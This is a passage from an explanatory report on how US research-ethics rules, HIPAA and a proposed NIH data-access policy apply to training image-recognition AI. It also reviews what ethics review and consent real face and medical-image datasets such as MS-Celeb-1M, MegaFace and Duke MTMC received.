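The final text of this condition also does not ban identifying people, although one commenter had asked the agencies to add a ban for publicly available datasets. A lab can therefore scrape unlabelled photographs, identify the people in them and remain exempt.

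A second way to qualify is to record the information without identifiers. Investigators may look at named records, but the notes or files they keep must not readily reveal who the people are, directly or through a code, and they must not contact or re-identify those people. This suits a radiologist who copies scans from patients' files without the names. Since the 2017 revision, the records don't have to exist when the project starts, so the radiologist can include scans that the hospital will take next year.

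Under the third condition, a project qualifies if it only collects and analyses identifiable health information and the HIPAA Privacy Rule regulates the investigator's use of that information for research, health care operations or public health. The investigator may keep the patients' names. The agencies considered HIPAA's protections adequate because it generally requires either the patient's permission or a waiver from an ethics board or privacy board. They also did not want hospitals to have to follow two sets of rules for the same work.

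About half of the commenters who addressed this point thought that HIPAA was protective enough. Others objected that a privacy board has a narrower job than an ethics board, and that HIPAA's safeguards were not written to replace ethical and scientific review. HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and some of their contractors, so it may not cover a computer science department that receives named scans from a hospital for an AI project. Some commenters wanted the exemption to include such researchers if they followed HIPAA's safeguards anyway, but the agencies limited it to uses that HIPAA regulates.

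The exemption also covers research by or for a federal agency that uses information the government collected for non-research purposes, as long as three federal laws on privacy and information collection protect the data where they apply. A federal agency might be able to use this provision to train a face recogniser on visa photographs. Several commenters complained that these laws protect people less well than the Common Rule does.

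Two other exemptions, 46.104(d)(7) and (8), depend on broad consent, where people agree to future research that nobody has planned in detail. A board must still do a limited review. Somebody scraping the web doesn't have this consent but doesn't need it, because of the condition on public information.

The rule does not specify who at an institution must decide that a project is exempt. The agencies proposed regulating this but left it out of the final version. HHS recommends that investigators not decide by themselves that coded data involve no human subjects.

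A university can add its own checks. In *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County asks researchers to get in touch if they plan to merge public datasets and realise that this could make people easier to identify. Combining photographs from hundreds of websites seems like a good reason to contact the university.

### Watching people in public

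The exemption for secondary use does not cover new data that researchers gather themselves. Someone who sets up a camera needs a different one, 46.104(d)(2), which covers surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behaviour, including by video. The project must satisfy one of three conditions:

- The researcher records the information in a way that does not readily reveal who the people are.
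- Disclosing it would not reasonably expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The information does identify people, and a board has carried out a limited review of the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality.

The agencies reasoned that public behaviour is open for others to see, so a researcher who watches it isn't intruding, even if the people don't know they are being watched. But the research isn't exempt if the researcher interferes. The agencies gave the example of offering passers-by a supposedly lost wallet to see who takes it.

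This reasoning fits a researcher with a notebook who counts how many people hold a door open. Video for face recognition is different because it preserves each person's face, which the researcher can later compare with other pictures. The exemption allows visual recording without making that distinction.

### Three invented projects

Suppose three university teams, each with a federal grant, want to publish new image-recognition methods. The first scrapes a million photographs of named people from news sites and public profiles. The second uses 100,000 CT scans from its university's hospital to train software that finds tumours. The third films from a window as students walk along a campus path, to test face recognition at a distance.

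| Test | Scraped photographs | Hospital CT scans | Students on a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the team? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it research? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it about living people? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Is there contact with them? | No | No | No |
| Is the information private? | Mostly not | Yes | Probably not |
| If private, is it identifiable? | Yes | Depends on access to names | Probably |
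| If needed, does an exemption apply? | Yes, as public information | Usually, through missing identifiers or HIPAA | Probably, as public behaviour |

The scraped photographs don't need review because they aren't private. If somebody at the university argues that a few are private, such as pictures reposted from a closed album, the team can rely on the exemption for publicly available information. No board has to vote on the project, and the team can keep the names in the dataset.

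The result changes if a social network instead gives the team a million pictures from users' private albums. These pictures come with names and aren't available to the public, and HIPAA doesn't apply to them. Even if the team removed the names, it would have trouble claiming that its records no longer reveal who the people are, because good software can use a clear photograph of a face to find one person among 12 million. This project should go to a review board, even though the pictures could look exactly like the scraped ones.

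The CT scans are private, so the next question is whether the team can identify the patients. If the engineers receive coded scans and can't get the key, and nobody on the team can look up the patients, the project has no human subjects. If a hospital radiologist with access to the records joins the team, it does, but it may still be exempt because the team records no identifiers or because HIPAA regulates the radiologist's use of the scans. A hospital project can therefore avoid full review under the Common Rule almost as easily as a scraping project can. But a project exempt because of HIPAA still faces another check, which a project exempt for using public information does not.

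The Common Rule would probably require board review if the engineers worked outside HIPAA and wanted to keep the patients' names, perhaps to add later diagnoses. Neither of the exemptions that helped the radiologist would then apply.

The case of the students is the least certain. They know that others can see them, so they can't reasonably expect that nobody is observing them, and on that reading the footage is not private. A board member might reply that being seen for a few seconds differs greatly from being on file for years. If the board agreed, the footage would count as private, and it would probably be identifiable too, because the university has an identity photograph of nearly every student.

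The team would then consider the exemption for public behaviour. Footage of people walking to a lecture is unlikely to damage anyone's reputation, though it might if the path leads to a clinic or a protest. In that case a board could do the limited review of privacy safeguards, but this would not require the team to ask the students for consent. The limited review isn't available for research on children, so the team would need to treat any students who legally count as children separately.

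If the team stops students and asks them to walk past the camera again, the students become human subjects because the team has interacted with them. The exemption for observing public behaviour no longer fits because the team has interfered. Another exemption, for brief and harmless behavioural interventions with adults who agree beforehand, might apply, but a board could also decide to review the whole project.

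Once a team puts the student footage online, another lab that downloads it is making secondary use of publicly available information, which is exempt even if the original filming needed review. The same applies to hospital scans. The breast-cancer team followed this logic when it used scans from Duke University without consent because the scans were public.

If a company did each project with its own money, the Common Rule would not apply to any of them, but the practical effect would vary a lot. It would make little difference for the scraped photographs, because the university team did not need a board's approval either. The company would only avoid having to confirm this with a university office.

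The company still has to get the CT scans from a hospital, which has to follow HIPAA before releasing them. If the company wants to sell the software as a medical product, it may also have to follow the FDA's rules. If a company wants to film students on a university campus, the university could refuse or insist on its own review, but no ethics board would be involved if the company filmed on a city street.

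### What the government's advisers thought

In advice approved in October 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections thought that the exemptions for public information and for records without identifiers could cover much AI research, although the government had not developed them with AI in mind. The committee therefore considered much of this research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of people's rights and welfare.

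SACHRP was worried about both social media posts and patient records. People might not have posted on social media if they had known how researchers would use their posts. Patients have even less choice, since they have to give a hospital information to get treatment. Removing names from their records may not protect them for long, because someone could identify them by combining datasets. The committee also doubted that the line between public and private still matches what people think deserves protection, and asked the health secretary to consider a clearer definition.

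It did not expect review to achieve much under the existing rules. The few AI projects that fail to qualify for an exemption would probably count as minimal risk, because collecting and using people's data has become "a ubiquitous reality of everyday life", and so could get expedited review. The board would very likely waive consent too, because having to ask everyone would make the research impracticable. The main protections left would be fair selection of subjects and safeguards for privacy.

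The Code of Federal Regulations defines minimal risk relative to the risks of daily life, which makes the reasoning a bit circular. If companies collect more photographs of people, daily life becomes riskier, and a new face dataset looks harmless by comparison.

Still, the committee may be right about the risk to each person in a training set, since being in one seems to make somebody only slightly easier to recognise. The larger harm comes from how others use the finished software, and it can affect people whose photographs the team never had. SACHRP expected boards to leave most such group harms out of their decisions, because the rule bars them from considering the long-range effects of applying new knowledge.

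Removing the exemption for public information would do little on its own to protect people in scraped datasets, because most of their photographs would still not count as private, and a review board would probably waive consent for the projects that did reach it. A reviewer could ask for better security or limits on sharing, which would be more protection than people in these datasets get now.

SACHRP's advice is not binding, and the government has not rewritten the rule in response. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, a continuously updated online version of the regulations, still cited the 2017 revision as its source. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed the use of identifiable private information to develop AI as an issue policymakers might want to consider.

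## What review and consent do clinical images get in practice?

A US hospital can lawfully give a researcher a patient's scan in five main ways, and only one involves asking the patient. In the other four, a board, an expert or the hospital decides. Many public collections of medical images don't mention ethics approval, so it is often hard to tell how carefully anyone reviewed them.

### Five ways out of the hospital

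The HIPAA Privacy Rule applies to hospitals regardless of who pays for the research. By default, the patient signs an authorisation form permitting a particular use of their data. This works well for a new study, where the researchers meet each participant anyway, but badly for 100,000 old scans of people who may have moved or died.

According to the regulation's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital can do without authorisation if it has documents showing that an ethics board or a privacy board has waived it. The board has to be satisfied on three points:

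- The use poses no more than a minimal risk to the patients' privacy.
- The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
- They could not practicably do it without the patients' identifiable information.

According to Emory University's *Waiver or Alteration of HIPAA*, to show that the privacy risk is minimal, researchers need adequate plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as the research allows, unless there is a health or research reason to keep them. The University of Oregon also lists written assurances that the researchers won't reuse the information or pass it on, with some exceptions.

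A team training software to spot pneumonia can promise to destroy the identifiers, but a team building a face-recognition training set could hardly do so, because the software learns from the faces themselves. But a pneumonia team that can use de-identified X-rays shouldn't get a waiver, because it doesn't need identifiable information.

Even with a waiver, the hospital may give researchers only the information the project needs, and it can't send a whole medical record without a specific justification, according to eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. To decide what the project needs, the hospital may reasonably rely on the board's paperwork.

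The remaining routes don't require review by a board. A hospital can release a limited data set, which leaves out 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, phone numbers and medical record numbers. The recipient has to sign a contract stating who may use the data and for what. In it, the recipient promises to keep the data safe, report any misuse, hold its contractors to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients.

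If the hospital learns that the recipient keeps breaking the contract, it must try to stop the violations. If that fails, it must cut off the data and report the recipient to the US health secretary. A recipient that is itself subject to HIPAA also violates HIPAA by breaking the contract. A computer science department outside HIPAA would mainly risk legal action by the hospital.

The last two routes de-identify the scan, so HIPAA no longer applies to it. In the first of these, someone with statistical expertise determines that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. The expert has to record the methods and results. The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically.

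In the second method, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, most address details, all dates except the year, device serial numbers and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that somebody could use what remains to identify a patient.

| Route | Who decides | What can stay in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The patient | Whatever the patient has agreed to |
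| Waiver | An ethics board or privacy board | Identifiers that the project needs |
| Limited data set | The hospital, under a contract with the recipient | Exact dates, ages, towns and ZIP codes |
| Expert determination | An expert | Anything that leaves only a very small risk |
| Removal of 18 identifiers | The hospital | Years, states and ages up to 89 |

Suppose a hospital in a small town X-rayed a 93-year-old woman's chest on 14 March 2021. If the hospital removes the listed identifiers, a researcher will see an X-ray of a woman aged "90 or older" from her state in 2021, possibly with the first three digits of her ZIP code. In a limited data set, the researcher could see her exact age, the date, the town and the full ZIP code. These details are much more useful for studying how pneumonia develops over a week or spreads through a county, but a neighbour might recognise her from them.

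Recipients of a limited data set may not identify the patients, because their contract forbids it. HIPAA requires no contract for de-identified data, so it does not stop a recipient from trying to work out who the patients are, though a hospital can impose its own terms. The hospital can also keep a code that lets it trace a scan back to the patient, provided that it doesn't derive the code from information about the patient or tell anyone else how to reverse it.

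### Is a head scan a "comparable image"?

The list of 18 identifiers includes "full face photographic images and any comparable images", so a hospital that uses this route has to remove a patient's portrait. The eCFR section doesn't define "comparable", so it's unclear whether the hospital also has to remove a brain scan that shows the shape of the face. The section dates from December 2000 and was last amended in 2013, six years before the Mayo team first matched faces rebuilt from MRI scans to photographs.

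In a March 2026 letter to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, OpenNeuro accepted that faces rebuilt from MRI scans "could potentially be considered comparable" to full-face photographs. NIH printed the letter in its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*. The concession is notable because OpenNeuro is an online archive that exists to share brain scans openly, but it falls well short of saying that the rebuilt faces are comparable to photographs.

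The main reason to treat an intact head scan like a face photograph is that software can rebuild the face from it and match it to a picture of the patient, at least within a small group. The main reason not to is that the hospital releases grey slices through a head, and nobody can recognise the patient from them without processing.

The first reading fits the purpose of the list better, but it means that as face-matching software improves, a scan that a hospital once released properly could stop qualifying.

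Whether an intact head scan counts as a comparable image affects two of the five routes, because full-face photographs and comparable images are also on the shorter list of identifiers that must be removed from limited data sets. If it does count, a hospital can't release the scan under either route without removing the face. To release it intact, the hospital would need the patient's authorisation, a board's waiver or an expert's opinion. An expert might approve intact scans for one laboratory with good security, but would find it harder to approve them for an open website, where anyone could download them.

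Even if a hospital decides that a head scan is not a comparable image, the list of 18 also covers biometric identifiers and "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and the shape of someone's face could arguably be either. The "actual knowledge" condition is another obstacle, though a hospital could argue that reading about an experiment on 157 volunteers is different from knowing that somebody can identify the patient in a particular scan.

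Many researchers avoid the question of review and consent by defacing scans, which means using software to remove the face from the image. OpenNeuro describes this as common practice among neuroimaging researchers before they share structural MRI scans, particularly when anyone will be able to download them. Defacing resolves the question only if the software removes the whole face.

### What public datasets report

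These rules set out what a hospital may do. Outsiders usually have to rely on the creators' documentation to learn what happened to a particular set of images, and dental datasets often have very little of it.

A 2025 review by Hao and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* found 105 openly available datasets of mouth, jaw and face images. They came from 21 countries and contained 437,538 images in total. According to *Open Oral–Maxillofacial Imaging Datasets* (2025), a summary by the International Association of Oral and Maxillofacial Surgeons, 83.8% of the datasets did not disclose any ethics approval, which leaves about 17 that did. Many more, 61.9%, stated the terms of reuse.

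A smaller survey had similar results. Uribe, Issa and colleagues (2024), in *Publicly Available Dental Image Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, screened 131,028 records and kept 16 datasets of at least 50 images each. Five of the 16 reported ethical approval, and seven explained how the images were anonymised. Only 5.9%, or about one dataset, reported patient consent.

A board may have approved a project even if the dataset doesn't mention a review, because whoever uploaded the files may not have thought to include it. But someone who downloads the images can't tell that case from one where a dentist simply posted a folder of patients' X-rays.

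These figures are also a poor guide to clinical imaging as a whole. Both surveys covered open data, and Uribe and colleagues excluded datasets available only on request, so they missed many of the most tightly controlled collections. Most of their images came from dental clinics, which are probably less likely than large hospitals to have an ethics board. Only two of the 16 datasets came from the United States, so the results are weak evidence of how well American hospitals follow HIPAA.

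Once images are public, later users may not need a review of their own. *DentoMorph-LDMs*, a study that trained software to generate artificial dental images, used 2,255 images of adults and children from Kaggle, a website for sharing data. According to its ethics statement, the work needed neither board approval nor consent because the images were public and anonymous. The study describes all the images as X-rays, but some show conditions that X-rays don't normally reveal, such as mouth ulcers and discoloured teeth, so it is hard to be confident about where the images came from.

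When an ethics board did review a study, it often waived the need for patients' consent. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models for Automatic Segmentation of the Mandibular Canals* used CT scans of jaws to train software that finds the channels carrying nerves through the bone. The ethics board of a dental hospital at Shandong University in China approved the study. It waived consent because the team used existing scans, did not intervene in treatment and analysed the data anonymously.

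The team then posted the full set of raw scans on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, where the public can now get them. A board reviewed the study when it began, but the study's ethics statement doesn't mention the release. A jaw scan can also include the skin of the lower face, depending on how much of the head the machine captures.

Public chest X-ray datasets also vary in whether patients consented. A review board waived consent for the Vietnamese children's X-rays, while patients in the Colombian COVID-19 dataset agreed to the use of theirs. Still, people who sign a form while being admitted to hospital in a pandemic probably don't expect strangers to download their X-rays.

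### When researchers do ask

Asking people for permission to share their data is much easier when researchers are already talking to them. Addis, Glube and colleagues (2026), in *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute*, examined the paperwork for 244 studies at a research institute in a geriatric hospital. Of the 91 studies that began in or after 2023, 55 planned to share data, and 44 of those gave participants a choice about sharing.

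The team also had consent records for 2,912 participants in 33 studies. More than 98% had agreed to let researchers share their data for unspecified future use.

These participants had already volunteered for research, and patients who came to a hospital only for treatment might be warier. Agreeing to data sharing in general also differs from agreeing to let anyone download the data. But the result weakens one possible excuse for not asking, that too many people would refuse. It doesn't help with old scans, where the difficulty is finding the patients.

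### NIH's plan to restrict head images

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a policy that would normally require controlled access when researchers share any of 11 types of data from the research it funds. These include genomic data, personal health data, biometric identifiers and "imaging data of the human face or head regions".

The definition of head imaging covers photographs, X-rays, ultrasound, 3D models and functional scans, which record brain activity. It would include a dental X-ray or an ordinary photograph of a participant's face. A chest X-ray is not head imaging, but it would probably count as personal health data if it came with a diagnosis.

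The definition of biometric identifiers is narrower and includes a facial image only if somebody has enrolled it in a biometric system, such as the one that unlocks a phone. But the head-imaging category covers face photographs anyway, so the policy could also restrict a face-recognition training set, though only if NIH had supported the research.

Under the NIH's proposed policy, a repository would have to review each request before granting access, check who the applicant is, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a demanding security standard. Registration alone would not be enough. Most open repositories now grant access once people agree to the terms of use, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* (2026).

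There are two exceptions. Researchers could share data openly if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. They could also do so if participants had given informed consent that explicitly mentioned open sharing without controls and the researchers' institution decided that this posed a "very low risk".

The consent exception would not help a team whose board had waived consent, since none of the patients would have agreed to open sharing. An NIH-funded team in the position of the Shandong researchers could still study its jaw scans, but it could not put them on an open website unless the legal exception applied. The policy would not force anyone to withdraw data they had already shared, although institutions should assess the risk.

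### Why neuroscientists object

NIH published 142 responses to its request for comments. Many neuroscientists accept that some data need protection but think the draft policy covers far too much. The consortium behind the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large American study of young people, told The Transmitter that the policy would apply to nearly all NIH-funded research on people, whether or not anyone could identify them.

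The categories are broad partly because NIH took many of them from a Justice Department rule meant to keep Americans' data from hostile governments. The concern was therefore not only how easily a scan identifies someone.

In its letter, OpenNeuro focuses on the risk of identification and objects that the draft does not distinguish intact head scans from defaced ones. It cites the simulation of defaced scans in a city-sized population, which two of the letter's signatories, Anita Jwa and Russell Poldrack, helped produce. The simulation is reassuring about the risk that strangers will identify participants, but less so about the risk from anyone who already knows that a person took part.

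Functional MRI scans can more reasonably be treated as anonymous, because they generally don't capture the face in enough detail to reconstruct it. Patterns of brain activity can be distinctive enough to link two scans of the same person. But as with chest X-rays, identifying that person by name requires another scan already labeled with their name, and there is no widely accessible database of named brain scans.

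The letter proposes three levels of protection instead:

- Controlled access by default for raw scanner files and scans that still show the face.
- Open sharing for defaced scans that meet a set standard.
- Open sharing by default for scans that never showed the face and for results such as brain measurements.

This would match the restrictions to the risk much better than a single rule for every picture of a head. Its weak point is the standard for defaced scans, because someone would need to check the output of a program that leaves part of the face on one scan in ten. The letter does call for documented quality checks.

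OpenNeuro also argues that the information accompanying a scan is often more dangerous than the scan. It would keep controls on details such as illegal behaviour, rare diseases and precise locations. In its view, most studies of how people think contain little that could seriously harm participants, and few criminals would bother to identify them.

Another complaint is that NIH has not explained what "very low risk" means or who should judge it. Brain researchers often already ask participants to agree to open sharing, so many studies could meet the consent condition. But an institution without the expertise to assess the risk might restrict every head scan to be safe, even those whose owners wanted to share them.

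The ABCD consortium estimates that meeting the security standard could cost an institution from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California San Diego, points out in comments published by NIH that the standard was written for government information that could affect national security. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, expects the extra work to fall hardest on institutions with less experience or money.

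The University of Michigan Medical School thinks the existing rules are adequate and that privacy failures happen because people don't follow them. If so, adding requirements may not help much. OpenNeuro wants NIH to test whether controlled access makes re-identification less likely before imposing it, which seems reasonable given the expense.

The policy proposals are still under consideration, according to a Harvard Medical School list of regulatory changes with entries as recent as 16 November 2026.

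If NIH adopts the draft, the main change for patients will be that a repository decides who else can download their scans. A board may already have decided whether researchers could use those scans. Patients whose consent a board had waived would still have no say.

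## What review did real face datasets get?

Ethics committees oversaw some of the early face datasets, and the people in them had agreed to pose. The large web datasets that followed generally didn't need a committee's approval. In the best-known case where a committee approved the filming, the researchers broke its conditions. Much of what outsiders know about these projects comes from journalists and critics, who looked hardest at the ones that seemed worst, so the famous cases are not a fair sample of the field.

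### How the datasets grew

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 datasets of ordinary still photographs that were available online. They left out video, 3D scans, infrared images and drawings. Together, the datasets contained 145 million images of 17.7 million people.

They divide the history at three events. In 1996 the US government released FERET, the first large collection of faces for researchers. In 2007 a university team published Labeled Faces in the Wild, the first face dataset to use uncontrolled pictures from the web. In 2014 Facebook trained a network called DeepFace on four million of its users' photographs. The network was nearly as good as humans at telling whether two pictures show the same person.

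| Period | Datasets | Average number of images | Average number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

The last average evidently leaves out the largest dataset in the survey, a NIST test set with 14.4 million people. That set alone would bring the average across 45 datasets to at least 320,000 people.

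The survey also couldn't include technology companies' private collections. According to Adam Harvey Studio's *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”* (2021), Google reportedly had more than 200 million images of 8 million people, and Facebook had more than 500 million images of 10 million people. University researchers turned to the web partly because they had no access to these collections.

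Cost also limited the size of datasets made by photographing people in person. FERET took three years, 15 rounds of photography and $6.5 million of government money to photograph 1,199 people, or about $5,400 per person. At that price, MegaFace, a later web dataset with 672,057 people, would have cost $3.6 billion. A bigger project would surely have cost less per person, and the grant may have paid for more than photography, but photographing 672,057 people in a studio would still have been impractical.

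Datasets built from web images also included children, who couldn't have consented for themselves. To add children to Labeled Faces in the Wild, which showed mainly adults, one team searched Google Images for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager". Raji and Fried note that the makers of such datasets rarely asked even the parents for consent.

Raji and Fried describe how consent became less common, but they don't report how many of the face datasets had approval from an ethics board. So there is no figure for face datasets to compare with the roughly 16% of open dental datasets that disclosed ethics approval.

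### Early datasets with consent

*Excavating “Excavating AI”* (Lyons, 2020) reports that ethics committees regulated the projects that produced FERET and two collections of facial expressions, JAFFE and Cohn-Kanade. The people pictured gave informed consent, and the terms of use allowed only non-commercial research. Lyons helped make JAFFE, so he isn't neutral, but his account fits what Raji and Fried found.

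JAFFE had ethics committee review, consent and written terms of use, but its pictures were still used outside those terms. The dataset shows Japanese women posing expressions such as surprise and anger. Lyons and two colleagues made it in 1996 to study how people perceive faces, and computer scientists later adopted it to train and test software. Until recently, anyone could download it after promising to follow the terms.

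In September 2019 an exhibition in Milan displayed the pictures without the women's permission. Visitors and professional photographers took pictures of the display and posted them online. A photograph of one woman's face went on sale at Getty Images, a commercial photo library. She was shocked when Lyons told her. He got the photograph removed after several days of emails and phone calls, but he could not track down all the others.

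The exhibition was meant to criticise the way engineers collect and label people's faces. Its organisers, the artist Trevor Paglen and the scholar Kate Crawford, and the host foundation maintained that showing the pictures was non-commercial research. Lyons considers this claim untenable because visitors bought tickets and a fashion brand held a companion event in a Paris restaurant.

An ethics committee protected the women in the JAFFE dataset while researchers photographed them, but afterwards only an honour code controlled who could have the pictures. JAFFE's owners now vet applicants for access.

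### Company datasets

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help researchers train software to recognise celebrities. The dataset contained 10 million web images of 100,000 people, and came with a list of 900,000 more names for researchers to work on. Microsoft didn't tell the people pictured. It didn't have to take the project to an ethics board, because the Common Rule does not cover a company that pays for its own research.

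Many of the "celebrities" were not famous in any ordinary sense. Adam Harvey Studio found journalists, musicians, academics and activists among the names, including several prominent critics of surveillance. They included Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer privacy law.

Microsoft removed the dataset in April 2019, around the time the Financial Times reported on it. Microsoft later told the newspaper that it had done so "because the research challenge is over". Peng, Mathur and Narayanan doubt this in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), because the end of a challenge is not a common reason to delete a dataset and the removal came days after a critical report. Microsoft never asked anyone to stop using the pictures, and in November 2019 one of its researchers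 published a paper that used them.

IBM's Diversity in Faces had a more sympathetic purpose, which was to help researchers study and reduce bias in face-recognition software. Such software often makes more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, partly because the training data contain too few of them. IBM assembled about a million photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. Like Microsoft, it is a private company and didn't need an ethics board's approval.

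IBM promised to remove people's photographs if they asked. Lyons objects that informed consent means nothing unless it comes before the photographs are used. Removal is also difficult in practice, because people have to discover that they are in the dataset before they can ask to leave it, and IBM can't remove a photograph from copies that other researchers already hold. Some of the people pictured later sued.

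A review board might have approved Diversity in Faces, given its aim and the minimal risk to each person. But the board could have asked whether IBM needed to use strangers' photographs and how the company planned to notify them.

### Pictures that were already public

Universities usually have ethics review boards, but a board may have little to review if the photographs are already public. The largest example is the University of Washington's MegaFace, whose 4.75 million faces came from Flickr images that Yahoo had released for research. All the images had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture under certain conditions.

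Such a licence settles copyright but doesn't show that the people pictured agreed. The MegaFace photographs came from 48,383 Flickr accounts but showed an estimated 672,057 people. Even if every account holder appeared in their own album, only about 7% of the people pictured could have chosen the licence. The rest were friends, relatives, children and passers-by.

A project like this could go ahead without full review, either under the exemption for public information or because the photographs weren't private. MegaFace's creators asked for research use only, and the licences of 69% of the images ruled out commercial use, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*. Companies still obtained the dataset. Public records requested by a New York Times reporter showed that it also reached the Turkish police, the Danish national police, the American defence contractor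 Northrop Grumman and the founder of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces.

Someone who downloads the dataset can also trace the people in it. Each photograph comes with a link to the original Flickr page, according to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020). Finding the family's other pictures from there may take only a few clicks.

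The same article also covered Brainwash, a dataset of 11,917 images from a San Francisco café of that name. The café's owners had streamed the view from a corner camera online. A Stanford team used images from three days in 2014 to train software that finds people's heads in a crowd. The software does not recognise anyone, and most of the faces are blurry, so the risk to any one customer was smaller than the risk to a person in MegaFace.

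Stanford declined to say whether the customers knew about the camera. A spokesperson, E.J. Miranda, told the newspaper that ethics boards often require consent, but not when "existing images are used from the public domain". Miranda also said that Stanford applies less scrutiny when its researchers didn't create the raw data. He named four university offices that might have to approve such a project but did not say whether any of them had. The ethics board declined to comment.

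At the time, the exemption for public information covered only data that already existed when a project began. Adam Harvey Studio reports that a Stanford researcher recorded the live feed. If so, the images did not exist before the project, and they would fit the exemption badly. The team could still argue that it didn't need an exemption, because customers in a busy café can't expect privacy. That is a reasonable argument about being seen by other customers, but people in a café may not expect a worldwide audience.

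Stanford removed the dataset "at the request of the depositor" in 2019, a month after the Financial Times mentioned it. By then, researchers at a Chinese military university had used the images. People at Megvii, a Chinese company, also cited the dataset in papers. The United States has blacklisted Megvii over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Megvii has protested the blacklisting and says it forbids clients to use its technology illegally.

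The café and the hospital both recorded people, customers in one case and patients in the other, for ordinary purposes before researchers got involved. But the hospital has to satisfy HIPAA before it hands over any records, while the café had already put its footage online.

### Filming students

A review board did approve the research behind Duke MTMC (short for "multi-target, multi-camera"), a dataset that shows about 2,000 people, mostly students, at Duke University in North Carolina. Eight cameras recorded people walking between lectures so that researchers could test software that follows a person from one camera to the next. The software uses clothing and build as well as faces, so Duke MTMC isn't strictly a face-recognition training set, but it has similar uses.

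The team departed from what the board had approved by filming outdoors rather than indoors and by releasing the footage without protections. The dataset came out in 2016 and quickly became popular. Adam Harvey Studio counted more than 90 research projects in China that acknowledged using it in 2018 alone. Some involved companies that supply surveillance technology to the Chinese authorities.

The problem came to light in 2019, after Adam Harvey and the Financial Times investigated. Duke held an internal inquiry, and the researcher apologised to students in the campus newspaper. Because the study had been approved, the university had rules to enforce and could explain what went wrong, whereas nobody could demand an explanation from Microsoft. But the footage had been online for about three years before the inquiry.

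Few people saw the apology, either. The dataset's official page simply disappeared, so a researcher in another country looking for it would not have learned that the dataset had broken a board's rules. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) call this problem "sparsity", meaning that information about a dataset exists but doesn't reach the people who need it.

A project at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs came even closer to the invented case of the students on a path. To build a dataset for testing face recognition, researchers photographed more than 1,700 students and staff through an 800 mm lens from an office window, far enough away that nobody could notice. US military and intelligence agencies paid for the work, so the Common Rule probably applied, though the team might still have qualified for the exemption for observing public behaviour.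 *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) lists the dataset as withdrawn.

At ETH Zurich, the makers of the Wildtrack dataset put up signs to tell students about the filming. Most people in the videos walk past without reacting, although one student gave a camera the middle finger. Adam Harvey Studio regards this filming as forced consent. Putting up signs was better than filming secretly, but someone who needed to get to a lecture had little chance to refuse. The team then made the videos public.

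### Visa photographs and mugshots

NIST's face-recognition tests use photographs that people gave to the government for other reasons. Some came from the State Department's archive of Mexican visitors' visas, which required applicants to supply a photograph.

For its first test of commercial software, in 2000, NIST had 13,872 images of about 1,462 people. The 2013 round used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

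NIST's research office at least considered whether the testing was human subjects research, and decided it was not. But the office was judging its own institution's project, so it was less independent than a hospital's ethics board.

NIST also protects the photographs much better than the makers of most web datasets do. It runs the companies' software itself, so the developers never get copies they could leak or train on. Nobody appears to have asked the visa applicants for permission, but the tests have not put their photographs on file-sharing sites.

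Some government photographs do not get this treatment. Some agencies have released sets of mugshots, often of people who have died and whom the Common Rule no longer protects. Researchers have also used mugshots to study ageing. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* describes software trained to estimate age from front and side mugshots. Its developers hope it may help measure how healthy someone is.

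### Use after withdrawal

Copies of a dataset remain on other people's computers after it is removed from its official website. To find out how much difference the 2019 withdrawals made, Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, Duke MTMC or datasets derived from them. They read a sample of about one in five and recorded which had used the data.

In the sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it 54 times and Duke MTMC 73 times, which scales up to roughly 270 and 365 uses. Some of these projects must have begun before April 2019 or already been waiting for a journal's decision by then, so the figures don't show that hundreds of researchers ignored a withdrawal. The team probably also missed some uses, because it had no complete list of derived datasets.

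Similarly, an earlier count by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* found at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used the Duke footage. Many appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences, whose reviewers evidently did not object.

Most of this use relied on derived datasets or trained networks rather than the original files. All but one of the 73 uses of Duke MTMC relied on derived datasets, mainly a set of cropped pictures of pedestrians that remained online. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses involved the original, 17 involved derived datasets, and 26 involved networks that somebody else had already trained on it. Such a network is a file of numbers that contains no photographs, so it still works after every copy of the pictures is gone.

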